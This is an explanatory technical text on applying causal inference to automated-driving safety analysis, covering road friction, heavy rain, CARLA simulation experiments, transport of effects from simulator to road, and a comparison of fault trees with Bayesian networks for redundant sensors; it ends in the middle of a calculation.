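Koopmann and colleagues use heavy rain to show how much depends on the definition of the condition. They cite two official thresholds.

| Weather organisation | Over an hour | In a short burst |
|---|---|---|
| American Meteorological Society | More than 7.6 mm | More than 0.76 mm in 6 minutes |
| Deutscher Wetterdienst (Germany) | More than 10 mm | More than 1.7 mm in 10 minutes |

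A steady 9 mm in an hour is heavy rain by the American definition but not by the German one. The same goes for a shower that drops 1 mm in six minutes and then stops. An engineer who pools American and German recordings labelled "heavy rain" therefore mixes two conditions. The threshold also affects the result. If it is very low, most "heavy" rain is light and the effect may vanish.

Even with an agreed threshold, do(heavy rain) is ambiguous. An intervention sets a variable to one value, but "more than 10 mm in an hour" includes both 11 mm and 60 mm, and braking distance depends on the amount of water. In an invented example, rain between 10 and 20 mm per hour lengthens a stop by 2 metres, and heavier rain lengthens it by 10. In a town where 90 per cent of heavy rain falls in the lower band, heavy rain adds 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 metres on average. In a town with the same tyres and asphalt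 but an even split between the bands, it adds 6 metres.

So do(heavy rain) could mean any of several interventions. The adjustment formula still gives a result, but it is an average over the rain rates in the data, weighted by how often each occurs. This corresponds to an experiment in which the rate is drawn at random from the local heavy rain. Koopmann and colleagues list such stochastic interventions, which set a distribution instead of a single value, as a possible extension. The comparison value is also ambiguous, since "no heavy rain" covers both a dry road and rain at 9 mm per hour. The simplest remedy is to record the rate and estimate the effect at several levels, as in the luminance example.

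Reduced friction is ambiguous in the same way. Black ice and wet leaves can both bring the friction coefficient below 0.4, but ice leaves far less grip. The variable in the framework is also an average over the road surface and the tyres, so worn tyres on a uniform road and good tyres on a road with one icy patch can have the same value. The vehicle with worn tyres will need more distance for every stop, while the other may slide only if it brakes on the patch.

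### Four questions about a slippery road

Once the condition has a definition, the analyst works through four questions.

| Question | In the friction example |
|---|---|
| Does the graph explain how the condition arises? | Do weather, temperature, tyres and driving account for how friction falls to 0.4 or below? |
| Does the condition explain the measured criticality? | How much of the average criticality would disappear if friction were never reduced? |
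| How large is the condition's effect? | What are the ACE and RCE of reduced friction on the metric? |
| Does a safety principle reduce the danger? | Does a rule against driving in freezing rain make reduced friction rarer or less harmful? |

Before asking any of them, the analyst checks whether the condition and the metric are associated. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a revised procedure in which the analyst refines or drops a condition if the association is too weak. This saves work, but it can remove conditions that have a causal effect. High luminance had the lowest miss rate in the log and the highest under intervention, so it would have failed the check. Snow might also fail if vehicles already drive slowly enough on it to keep the metric low.

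A safety principle is a rule that acts on a cause of the condition or on its consequences. In the preprint's example, the vehicle shall not operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. Koopmann and colleagues prefer such targeted rules to general ones like "always keep 5 metres from others". The general rule also lowers average criticality, but it doesn't help a vehicle that slides off an empty road, and it makes the vehicle keep needless distance from parked cars.

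They propose to evaluate the freezing-rain rule as an intervention on precipitation or temperature. But a rule about when to drive cancels some trips and doesn't change the weather. If freezing rain falls mostly on dark winter mornings, the rule also removes many dark trips, whereas do(temperature above 0 °C) would keep those trips and warm the air. The danger per remaining trip is therefore an ordinary conditional probability, which the operator can estimate from the log of past trips, provided the vehicles drive the remaining trips as before. The interventional quantity is the right one for measures that change the road, such as salting it.

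### Braking and steering threat numbers

To choose a metric, Koopmann and colleagues compared the requirements of the friction example with the properties of published metrics and found fifteen suitable. They chose a combination of two. The brake threat number divides the braking that a situation requires by the braking that is available. The steer threat number does the same for sideways acceleration. At a value of 1 or more, braking can no longer avoid the accident, according to *Brake Threat Number (BTN)*, an entry in the online catalogue Criticality Metrics. On a road with a coefficient of 0.4, the brake threat number is 3.2 / 3.9 ≈ 0.82 for the cyclist at 30 metres and 1.64 for the cyclist at 15 metres.

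Both numbers are worth examining because friction affects braking and steering differently. In an idealised calculation, a vehicle at speed *v* with friction coefficient *μ* stops within *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration. While it moves sideways by a distance *w*, it travels forward by *v*√(2*w*/(*μg*)). At 50 km/h, halving the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the stopping distance from 12.3 to 24.6 metres, but increases the distance needed to swerve by 1.5 metres only from 8.6 to 12.1 metres. Whether it is better to brake or steer therefore depends strongly on friction, as *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* notes for collision warning systems.

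The usual brake threat number measures the threat from another road user, but the friction context has no other road user. Koopmann and colleagues therefore define both numbers relative to a driving task, which is the set of all trajectories that meet given goals, such as taking a bend safely and in reasonable comfort. Each number is the acceleration required by the gentlest of these trajectories, divided by the acceleration available at the most slippery point on any of them.

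This makes the number conservative, because its two parts can come from different trajectories. Suppose one of two paths through a junction crosses a patch of ice. The gentlest path needs braking of 3 m/s² and the ice allows only 1.5 m/s², so the brake threat number is 2, even if the dry path allows 8 m/s². A value above 1 no longer necessarily means that the vehicle cannot complete its task. The preprint also leaves open how to combine the two numbers, because that would need calibration experiments. The abstract of the 2025 version names only the brake threat number as the outcome.

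### Some forty variables, nine to adjust for

The friction graph in the preprint has about forty variables, including the date, the weather, water film thickness, ice, leaves and oil on the road, surface roughness, tyre condition, and the vehicle's mass and planned movements. Nobody could record all of them. If the unmodelled influences are independent, the direct causes of a triggering condition always form an adjustment set, but the direct causes of friction are likely to include road-surface properties that an ordinary vehicle measures poorly.

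Koopmann and colleagues entered the graph into pgmpy, a software library that finds adjustment sets from the arrows alone. They marked the components of the metric, such as required acceleration, as unobserved so that none could enter an adjustment set. The resulting adjustment set has nine variables, all of which come from the vehicle.

| Adjustment variable | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tyre temperature | Sensor in the vehicle |
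| Tyre pressure | Sensor in the vehicle |
| Tyre type | Tyre markings |
| Wet-grip rating | Tyre markings |
| Planned steering | Planning software |
| Planned acceleration | Planning software |
| Forward speed | Satellite navigation |
| Wheel slip | Electronic stability control |
| Slip angle | Electronic stability control |

Wheel slip is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the vehicle over the road. The slip angle is the angle between the direction a wheel points and the direction it travels.

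The adjustment set contains no weather variable, although weather was the confounder in the luminance example. Rain and frost do lower friction, but in this graph all their other paths to the metric, such as the one through slower driving, include at least one of the nine variables in the set, so adjusting for them blocks those paths.

Adjusting for nine variables still requires a lot of data. The adjustment formula works with discrete values, and if the analyst divides each variable into three levels, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, each of which needs observations with and without reduced friction. Koopmann and colleagues warn that drone recordings of traffic may contain very little rain or strong wind. Using a fleet with identical tyres would reduce the number of combinations, but the results would apply only to those tyres.

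Friction is also hard to measure. The preprint proposes approximating it from vehicle sensors, but these readings are most reliable when the tyres are near the limit of their grip, as in hard braking and sharp bends. If the analyst keeps only the most reliable readings, the data over-represent situations with a high threat number, which can bias the causal estimate much as the stored takeovers did in the dusk example.

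### Does the vehicle slow down?

Forward speed belongs in an adjustment set only if friction does not affect it, but a cautious driver or a well-designed planner slows down on a slippery road. The traffic simulator SUMO has modelled this since version 1.14.0 with an optional device that lowers vehicles' maximum speed where friction is low.

Suppose a vehicle must be able to stop within 30 metres. It drives at 50 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the planner slows it to 35 km/h when the coefficient is 0.4.

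| Situation | Required braking | Available braking | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 50 km/h | 3.2 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² | 0.41 |
| Slippery road, still 50 km/h | 3.2 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 0.82 |
| Slippery road, 35 km/h | 1.6 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 0.40 |

With speed held fixed, reduced friction doubles the threat number. If the planner responds, the total effect is close to zero. The total effect describes how dangerous slippery roads are for this vehicle as it actually drives, and the effect at fixed speed describes what happens when it fails to detect the slippery surface. An analyst who adjusts for speed but reports the result as the total effect would greatly overstate the danger here.

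Adjusting for the nine variables moves the estimate towards the effect of reduced friction at fixed speed. Koopmann and colleagues compute the required acceleration from forward speed, planned acceleration and planned steering, all of which are in the adjustment set. With these held constant, the numerators of both threat numbers barely change, and friction acts through the available acceleration in the denominators. Much of that relationship is already known from tyre physics. The recordings would be most useful for learning how vehicles change their driving on slippery roads, which tyre physics does not describe, but the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

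Wheel slip raises a similar problem. The grip of a tyre depends on how much it slips, but a tyre on ice also slips more under the same braking. Drawing both arrows would create a loop. The usual solution is to give each variable a time:

- friction now → speed a second later → friction a second later

Speed before the vehicle reaches the ice is then a legitimate adjustment variable, while speed on the ice is a mediator. Koopmann and colleagues leave time out of the friction graph. For future work, they suggest dynamic causal models, in which each node is a process over time. Such models would also allow for several road users reacting to one another.

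### No estimate from the road

The preprint derives the graph and the adjustment set but leaves estimating the effect of friction from road data to future work. The abstract of the 2025 version presents the friction graph, the brake threat number and a discussion of data requirements, but reports no estimated effect either. The fourth question also remained open in practice. Neurohr and colleagues report that the project's work on safety principles was only theoretical because carrying it out would have taken too much effort.

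*Exploring pavement friction variability factors using ensemble trees and causal inference* (2025) applies causal methods to look for the causes of unexplained variation in friction measurements. This is relevant to the first of the four questions, but the paper does not address the danger to vehicles. Neurohr has applied the framework to driving simulator data, but for conditions other than reduced friction.

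### The right amount of rain from the wrong graph

The only effect sizes in the preprint come from a toy model of heavy rain and braking distance. The distance is either short (0) or long (1), so its expected value is the probability of a long distance. The ACE of heavy rain is 0.2 and the RCE is 1.5, so a long braking distance occurs in 60 per cent of cases under do(heavy rain) and 40 per cent under do(no heavy rain).

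A third measure takes into account how often it rains, which the ACE and RCE do not. Koopmann and colleagues define the explained share as

*σ* = 1 − E(metric | do(condition absent)) / E(metric).

In the toy model, *σ* is 0.1416, which implies that 46.6 per cent of all braking distances are long. If heavy rain never fell, this would drop to 40 per cent, so about a seventh of the long braking distances would disappear. Epidemiologists use the same kind of ratio to measure the share of a disease that a risk factor accounts for.

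Koopmann and colleagues also use the toy model to test graph quality. They treat one model as reality and compare it with a second model, which represents an expert's attempt to describe that reality. The variables include season, climate region and vehicle speed, and the expert assigns the wrong causes to heavy rain. Three measures compare the two models, and each equals zero for a perfect match.

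| What the measure compares | Score of the wrong graph |
|---|---|
| How often heavy rain occurs | 0 |
| Frequency and statistical dependencies together | 0.0141 |
| Strength of the causal influences | 0.0181 |

The first measure detects no error, because the expert's model produces exactly the right amount of rain. A safety rule based on that model could still fail, since it would act on something that does not cause the rain. The second measure detects the model's incorrect dependencies, but it cannot establish the direction of an arrow because it measures only association. The third estimates how much the distribution would change if someone cut the arrows leaving a variable and fed independent random values to the variables they pointed to. It then compares the results for the two models.

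It is hard to judge whether 0.0141 and 0.0181 are large, because Koopmann and colleagues give no threshold. They describe the measures as guidance for experts, to be used alongside statistical tests that they have yet to construct. With real recordings, random variation alone would push the scores above zero. Outside a toy model, the third measure is also limited because its definition requires the analyst to fill the same graph with real data and with model data. Calculating the "real" strength of each influence therefore depends on the assumption that the arrows are right. The measure can reveal that an influence is too strong or too weak, but it is unlikely to detect an arrow that points the wrong way.

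### Would an experiment be better?

A randomised trial needs no adjustment set. Koopmann and colleagues accept that trials can measure the effect of a condition and confirm individual arrows, but they argue against relying on trials for three main reasons. First, a trial addresses one causal question without examining the steps between cause and effect, so each further question needs another trial. Second, results from a test track or simulator apply to real traffic only if interventions have the same effects there. Third, experimenters may not create black ice on public roads, and obtaining informed consent from everyone nearby is almost impossible.

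One experiment can randomise friction, speed and tyre type together and measure the effect of each and how they interact, so the first objection is only partly right. It is right that a trial on friction cannot show what causes low friction, because the experimenter sets the surface, so studying how ice forms requires other data.

The second applies to recordings too. An estimate from traffic data avoids the artificial setting of the test track, but it is correct only if the causal graph is correct, which the data cannot fully confirm. A wetted or icy test surface is probably the more trustworthy source for the link between friction and stopping distance, since tyre physics is much the same on a track and on a street. Data on how often vehicles meet such surfaces, and at what speed, has to come from the road. An analyst can combine the two sources by measuring the physical link on the track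 and weighting the results by the conditions recorded in traffic.

The ethical objection is convincing for hazards but much weaker for remedies. Koopmann and colleagues themselves allow experiments that are reasonably certain to reduce criticality or leave it unchanged. On a random half of all trips, an operator could have the planning software lower the speed limit whenever it rains, then compare threat numbers between the halves. The trial would answer the fourth question, whether the rule makes driving safer, without the need to adjust for nine variables. It would not give the effect of rain or friction, and other road users would still not have consented to it.

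## Light, occlusion and rain at a simulated junction

The friction study did not produce an effect estimate. In September 2023, Neurohr used the same framework to estimate the effects of three other conditions: low illumination, parked cars that block the view, and heavy rain. The data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. He presented the results in his summer-school lecture, which was not peer reviewed, and he calls the implementation preliminary, so the experiment is best read as an early demonstration of the method.

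### 900 runs

The automated vehicle drives straight through a three-arm junction while a cyclist turns left across its path, ignoring the vehicle's right of way. Parked cars may stand between them. The vehicle relies on a front camera and YOLOv4, a neural network that locates objects in images. A simple driving program supplied with CARLA controls the vehicle, and an aggressive version of it controls the cyclist.

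Neurohr drew 900 combinations of settings at random, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Vehicle's target speed | 25 to 60 km/h |
| Cyclist's target speed | 10 to 25 km/h |
| Vehicle's starting point | Anywhere along 25 metres of road |
| Cyclist's starting point | Anywhere along 12 metres of the side road |
| Number of parked cars | 0 to 7 |
| Position of parked cars | Along 18 metres, on either side of the road |
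| Weather | Clear, heavy rain and other settings |

The outcome variable is the required longitudinal acceleration, the braking measure from the dusk example. Neurohr drew a causal graph for each condition, estimated its probabilities from the runs and calculated the effects of the interventions with pyAgrum, a software library for Bayesian networks.

| Comparison | ACE | RCE | Implied mean with the condition | Implied mean without it |
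|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low against high illumination | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 | 3.89 m/s² | 3.04 m/s² |
| Occlusion against none | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 | 4.46 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Heavy against low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 | about 3 m/s² | about 3 m/s² |

The last two columns follow from the published effects. The mean without the condition equals ACE / (RCE − 1), and adding the ACE gives the mean with the condition. For illumination, these are 0.85 / 0.28 ≈ 3.04 and 3.04 + 0.85 = 3.89. The rain figures are rough because the divisor, −0.01, is rounded.

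For a vehicle at 50 km/h, low illumination has an effect comparable to detecting the cyclist 25 metres away instead of 32, and occlusion has an effect comparable to detecting the cyclist at 22 metres instead of 39.

The same calculation shows that two labels in the lecture are probably swapped. Neurohr also gives a difference of 0.41 m/s² and a ratio of 1.14 for low against medium light, and a difference of 0.44 m/s² and a ratio of 1.13 for medium against high. The first pair implies a mean of 2.93 m/s² at medium light and the second implies 3.82 m/s², a gap too wide for rounding to explain. If the two labels are exchanged, the means become about 3.0 m/s² for high, 3.4 for medium and 3.9 for low, and all the figures agree to within rounding.

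Neurohr calls the effect of illumination significant but gives no confidence intervals. Suppose required braking has a standard deviation of 3 m/s² between runs (an invented figure) and each of the three light levels occurs in 300 runs. The 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two levels would then be about ±0.5 m/s². The occlusion effect and the full step from low to high illumination would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but neither half step would be. With 450 runs in each group, the margin for rain would be ±0.4 m/s², so the runs could not rule out a modest effect of rain even in the simulator.

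### What random settings guarantee

Nothing else in the scenario influences a setting that the engineer draws at random, so no arrow enters it and no back-door path begins there. Rule 2 of the do-calculus then applies without any adjustment:

E(braking | heavy rain) = E(braking | do(heavy rain)).

For any setting in the first table, comparing the average outcomes at two of its values gives the causal effect, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. This holds only if the settings are drawn independently of earlier results. Programs that search a simulator for failures usually choose each new setting based on earlier runs, which undoes the randomisation.

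Illumination and occlusion are not in that table. The light around the cyclist depends partly on the weather setting. Whether the parked cars hide the cyclist depends on where the cars are and where both road users start. Some of these settings also affect braking in other ways, so they are confounders.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Half of the cyclists start near the junction and half start far away, and occlusion adds exactly 2 m/s² in both groups.

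| Cyclist's start | Share of runs with occlusion | Braking if visible | Braking if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 20% | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Far | 60% | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

Among runs with occlusion, the average is (0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 5) / 0.8 = 4.75 m/s². Among runs without occlusion, it is (0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) / 1.2 ≈ 2.33 m/s². The difference of 2.42 m/s² overstates the effect because hidden cyclists more often come from the far start, where braking is harder even without occlusion. Adjusting for the starting point gives the correct effect of 2 m/s².

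A simulator can log every setting, so the confounders are always available. The engineer has to adjust for the settings that affect braking other than through occlusion and leave the rest, such as the number of parked cars, free to vary. Adjusting for every setting would make it impossible to estimate the effect of occlusion, because the settings together determine whether the parked cars hide the cyclist, and runs with identical settings are therefore either all occluded or all clear.

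Running each scenario twice and changing only the condition is often simpler. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes how to do this for weather in CARLA. The software records the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in a clear-weather run, then replays the same movements in fog, in rain and at night. The resulting images differ only in these conditions, which is practically impossible with real sensors. Because the replay also fixes the automated vehicle's movement, it isolates the effect on the image and on detection. Measuring the effect on braking requires runs in which the vehicle is free to react.

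### Rain that did nothing

The estimated effect of heavy rain was close to zero. Neurohr concludes that the vehicle fails in the simulation, but attributes the rain result to CARLA not implementing precipitation.

"Not implemented" needs some qualification because, according to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the weather settings do change the image from the ordinary colour camera, the type of sensor that Neurohr's vehicle used. They don't affect the other sensors or the physics of the vehicles. Increasing the rain doesn't wet the road or form puddles unless the user also changes the settings for those. The simulator's newer source code, in CARLA's *Weather.h* (2026), also has a rain effect for the camera view.

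The detector may therefore have received rainy images and coped, because the simulated rain hid too little. The simulation lacked the other main route from rain to danger, in which wet tyres lengthen stopping distances. Even a simulator with slippery roads might have shown little of this effect with the chosen outcome, because required braking depends on speed and distance, and not directly on grip. Low grip raises required braking only later in a run, when the vehicle has braked less than it needed to. The brake threat number from the friction study would change as soon as grip fell, because it divides required braking by available braking.

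The null result for rain may be correct for CARLA, but it would be a mistake to apply it to real roads. Randomisation removed the confounding, and more runs would only narrow the interval around zero. Neurohr noticed the problem because it is hard to believe that heavy rain has no effect. A missing mechanism is much harder to spot when the simulator produces a plausible number. For example, the illumination effect of 0.85 m/s² could be too small if the simulated camera produces less noise in the dark than a real one, or too large if the detector performs poorly on artificial images.

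Neurohr requires the simulator and its models to be valid for the study and treats simulated data as an optional supplement to test drives.

### Marking what differs

Few simulators are valid in every respect, so we need to know which of their differences from the road matter for a given effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat this as a problem to solve with the do-calculus. In their terms, an effect is transportable from the simulator to the road if experiments in the simulator and ordinary observations in both settings determine its value on the road.

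To draw a selection diagram, the engineer starts with a causal graph that both settings share and adds a node *S* with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. Leaving out an arrow requires the strong assumption that the variable's equation and unmodelled influences are the same in the CARLA simulator as on the street. If *S* had an arrow into every variable, the engineer would have to identify the effect from road data alone.

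The effect on the road is P(*y* | do(*x*), *s*), where *s* stands for "on the road". The engineer applies the three rules of do-calculus until no term contains both *s* and a do-operator, then estimates the terms with a do-operator from the simulator and the terms with *s* from road logs.

A difference in what causes the condition never matters, because do(*x*) removes the *S* arrow into the condition along with all other arrows into it. Seven out of eight draws in Neurohr's experiment included at least one parked car, which may be far more than at a real junction, but this does not distort the effect of occlusion.

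### An effect that reweighting can carry over

Speed does matter. The simulated vehicle was as likely to aim for 60 km/h as for 30, and few real junctions have such traffic. Suppose the engineer considers only clear daylight and trusts CARLA on how parked cars block the view and how the detector and brakes respond. The selection diagram is then

- occlusion → required braking
- speed → required braking
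- *S* → speed

Occlusion and speed together d-separate *S* from required braking, so rule 1 removes *s* from P(*y* | do(*x*), speed, *s*). Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property *S*-admissible. The transport formula is the reweighting for a different climate from the luminance example, with speed in place of weather and P* for probabilities on the road:

P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P*(*z*), summed over the values *z* of speed.

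The next figures are invented, but their averages come close to Neurohr's.

| Vehicle's speed | Braking if visible | Braking if hidden | Effect of occlusion | Share in simulator | Share on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | 43% | 80% |
| 40 km/h or more | 3.2 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 57% | 20% |

In the simulator, the effect is 0.43 × 1.2 + 0.57 × 2.6 ≈ 2.0 m/s². On the road, it is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 1.48 m/s², and the only road data the engineer needs to calculate this is a record of speeds.

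The formula changes if a real vehicle slows down when parked cars block its view. Speed is then a mediator, and the weights have to be the speeds that occur under each intervention, P*(*z* | do(*x*)). If 80 per cent of vehicles stay below 40 km/h with a clear view and 95 per cent do so with a blocked one, the two means are

- visible: 0.80 × 1.5 + 0.20 × 3.2 = 1.84 m/s²
- hidden: 0.95 × 2.7 + 0.05 × 5.8 ≈ 2.86 m/s²

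The effect falls to about 1.0 m/s², half the value in the simulator. Road logs can supply the new weights if nothing confounds parked cars and speed. Street width probably does, since narrow streets may have more parked cars and slower traffic. The engineer would therefore have to compare streets of similar width.

Engineers cannot choose the right formula from speed distributions alone because, as Pearl and Bareinboim stress, the choice depends on where in the graph a difference arises, which is causal knowledge. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) automate the decision for any selection diagram but assume that the analyst knows both settings well enough to draw it. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) studies how to find *S*-admissible variables when nobody knows the graph. Engineers who use a simulator have one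 advantage over medical researchers: one of their two settings is software, and they can read in its documentation that simulated rain does not affect the tyres.

### An effect that it cannot

For rain, the *S* arrow points at the mechanism under study:

- rain → image → required braking
- *S* → image

Reweighting by speed, traffic or the frequency of rain does not help, because the simulated effect of rain is too small at every speed and in all traffic. Road data are needed to estimate the real effect, but they may be confounded.

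Suppose a fleet's log covers two towns but omits the location, and average required braking is 3.0 m/s² in both dry and rainy weather. At least two explanations fit:

1. Nothing confounds rain and braking. The log then shows the causal effect, which is zero on average.
2. One town has open junctions, where dry-weather braking averages 2 m/s², and the other has narrow ones, where it averages 4. Rain adds 0.8 m/s² in both. The open town is also the wetter one and supplies half of the dry encounters but 90 per cent of the rainy ones. The dry average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0, and the rainy average is 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 3.0.

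The CARLA runs are compatible with both, since simulated rain works differently from rain in either town. No formula can therefore recover the effect from these sources. If the fleet recorded the location, adjusting for it would give the 0.8 m/s², but that estimate would come entirely from road data, not the simulator.

The simulator can still be useful if the engineer can divide the problem into stages. Pearl and Bareinboim's method allows an effect to be estimated in stages, each from a setting where its mechanism is trustworthy. The engineer could measure how real rain degrades the image and use CARLA only for the steps from degraded image to late detection to hard braking. This works if the detector responds to a simulated degraded image as it would to a real one.

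### Artificial rain, fog and glare

Rain facilities expose real sensors to real water, which avoids the problem of simulated drops, but the amount of water is still uncertain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN.

| Facility | Setting | Measured average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
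| CARISSMA | 10 mm/h | 8.7 mm/h | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 mm/h | 17.4 mm/h | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 mm/h | 31.2 mm/h | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 mm/h | 19 mm/h | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 mm/h | 39 mm/h | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 mm/h | 83 mm/h | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 mm/h | 139 mm/h | −21% |

An engineer who sets both machines to 50 mm/h makes two different interventions. Even within one facility, the rain varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues sampled 45 points in a test area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the rain along possible paths through it with natural rain. The rain on the two paths they preferred was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h, and only the first would be heavy rain by the German definition.

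The rain setting can also change more than the amount of rain. In an experiment that Xia and colleagues review, heavier artificial rain at first reduced the number of lidar points on a target, but the count partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops. An analyst who knew only the nominal intensities might attribute it to the heavier rain.

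*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with traffic from CARLA, degrades camera and lidar data at three calibrated fog densities and deliberately leaves radar data unchanged. According to its documentation, users should check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog. The first release has no annotations for pedestrians or two-wheelers, so it cannot be used to study failures to detect cyclists.

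Researchers increasingly use generative models to make simulated images look more realistic. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* describes CARLA's images as low in photorealism and passes them through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can also add snow. A realistic image is only indirect evidence that an experiment is valid, because a detector may react to details that people overlook. There is also little evidence on complete generated scenes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, announced its World Model for driving simulation in a February 2026 post, but *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) classes the post as a capability announcement, not independent validation.

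*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) describes the synthetic lens flare in the Flare7K++ dataset as realistic and says it helps neural networks cope with difficult light. This supports using the dataset for training. To estimate the effect of glare, an engineer would also need to know whether a detector misses as many cyclists under synthetic flare as under a real low sun.

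The most direct check is to estimate the same effect on a test track and in the simulator, for instance by filming a dummy cyclist on the track with and without a bright lamp and reproducing both scenes in the simulator. The miss rates need not agree. Suppose glare raises them from 5 to 8 per cent on the track and from 3 to 6 per cent in the simulator. The ACE is 3 percentage points in both, so the simulator gives the correct ACE in this scene despite its overconfident detector. The RCE is 1.6 on the track and 2.0 in the simulator, so an engineer who used the simulator's ratio would overstate the effect of glare.

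## Two redundant sensors: causal networks compared with fault trees

The simulated vehicle at the junction relied on a single camera. Many automated vehicles combine several sensors so that one can detect what another misses. The effect of a triggering condition then depends on how often it makes all of them fail at once. Safety engineers have long used fault trees to calculate the probability of such combined failures. Gansch and colleagues compare fault trees with a causal Bayesian network, using a hypothetical vehicle with two sensors and a fusion step that merges their detections into one list of objects.

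### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure under study, called the top event, is at the top. Basic events, such as a broken pump, are at the bottom, and each has its own probability. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it to analyse a ballistic missile in the 1960s.

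If the basic events are independent, the arithmetic is simple. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each input does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. In the tree that Gansch and colleagues draw for the two sensors, the top event is an object missing from the fused list:

- Sensor 1 is vulnerable if the object is small (20 per cent of objects) or largely occluded (10 per cent), which gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. It misses 5 per cent of objects when vulnerable, so its overall miss rate is 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014.
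- Sensor 2 is vulnerable if traffic is dense (40 per cent) and the object is far away (30 per cent), which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It misses 7 per cent when vulnerable, or 0.12 × 0.07 = 0.0084 overall.
- The fused list lacks the object if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.014 × 0.0084 = 1.176 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.18 in 10,000 objects.

A fault tree is useful even without the probabilities, because an engineer can turn its minimal cut sets directly into test scenarios. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events, all of which are needed, that causes the top event. This tree has two. Both contain dense traffic, a distant object and a miss by each vulnerable sensor. One also contains a small object, and the other also contains large occlusion.

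### Causes that the sensors share

Multiplying the input probabilities of an AND gate gives the wrong answer if the inputs depend on each other. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of a gate whose two inputs are the same event, which has a probability of 0.1. The gate's true probability is also 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01.

In a less extreme example with invented numbers, two redundant sensors each miss 1 per cent of all objects. Multiplying these rates gives 1 object in 10,000 missed by both. But if 5 per cent of objects appear in fog, where each sensor misses 10 per cent of them, and each misses about 0.53 per cent of the rest, then both miss more than 5 objects in 10,000, nearly all of them in fog. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still 1 per cent.

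Fault-tree analysts know about this problem and usually add the common cause as a separate basic event connected to both branches. Standard software can handle such shared events, so a "tree" may in practice be any directed acyclic graph.

In the two-sensor example, traffic is a shared cause because it also hides objects from sensor 1. In Gansch and colleagues' tables for their network, 15.4 per cent of objects are largely occluded in dense traffic and 6.4 per cent otherwise. A fault tree can represent this with independent events. Either something other than dense traffic hides the object (6.4 per cent), or traffic is dense and hides it (9.6 per cent of objects in dense traffic). For dense traffic, an OR gate then gives 1 − 0.936 × 0.904 ≈ 15.4 per cent, which matches the tables.

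Fault trees are therefore less restricted than Gansch and colleagues suggest when they criticise the tree structure. But the construction becomes clumsy once object size also affects occlusion and most variables have three levels instead of two. A causal Bayesian network represents such dependencies directly.

### The effect of dense traffic

The network has these arrows:

- traffic density → occlusion → sensor 1 → fusion
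- object size → occlusion
- object size → sensor 1
- traffic density → sensor 2 → fusion
- object distance → sensor 2

Traffic density is high for 40 per cent of objects, average for 30 per cent and low for 30 per cent. To save space, the next table gives the probabilities for sensor 1 at high and low density only. Each group of three figures is for large, partial and no occlusion, in that order.

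| Object size | Share of objects | Occlusion in dense traffic | Occlusion in light traffic | Missed by sensor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 27 / 40 / 33% | 5 / 55 / 40% | 4.95 / 4.0 / 2.5% |
| Normal | 40% | 20 / 45 / 35% | 10 / 40 / 50% | 3.0 / 1.5 / 0.5% |
| Large | 40% | 5 / 50 / 45% | 1 / 37 / 62% | 2.5 / 1.0 / 0.25% |

In dense traffic, sensor 1 misses 0.27 × 4.95 + 0.40 × 4.0 + 0.33 × 2.5 ≈ 3.76 per cent of small objects. The same calculation gives 1.45 per cent for normal objects and 0.74 per cent for large ones, so the average over all sizes is 1.63 per cent. In light traffic, the average is 1.37 per cent.

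Sensor 2 is much more sensitive to traffic. In dense traffic, it misses 6.4 per cent of far objects and 0.8 per cent of close ones. As 30 per cent of objects are far away, its average miss rate is 0.3 × 6.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.48 per cent. In light traffic, the average is 0.30 per cent.

The final step is the fusion. If both sensors miss an object, the fused list lacks it in 95 per cent of cases. If exactly one of them misses it, the list lacks it once in 10,000 cases. Once traffic density has a fixed value, nothing else in the graph makes the two sensors miss the same objects, so the analyst can multiply their miss rates:

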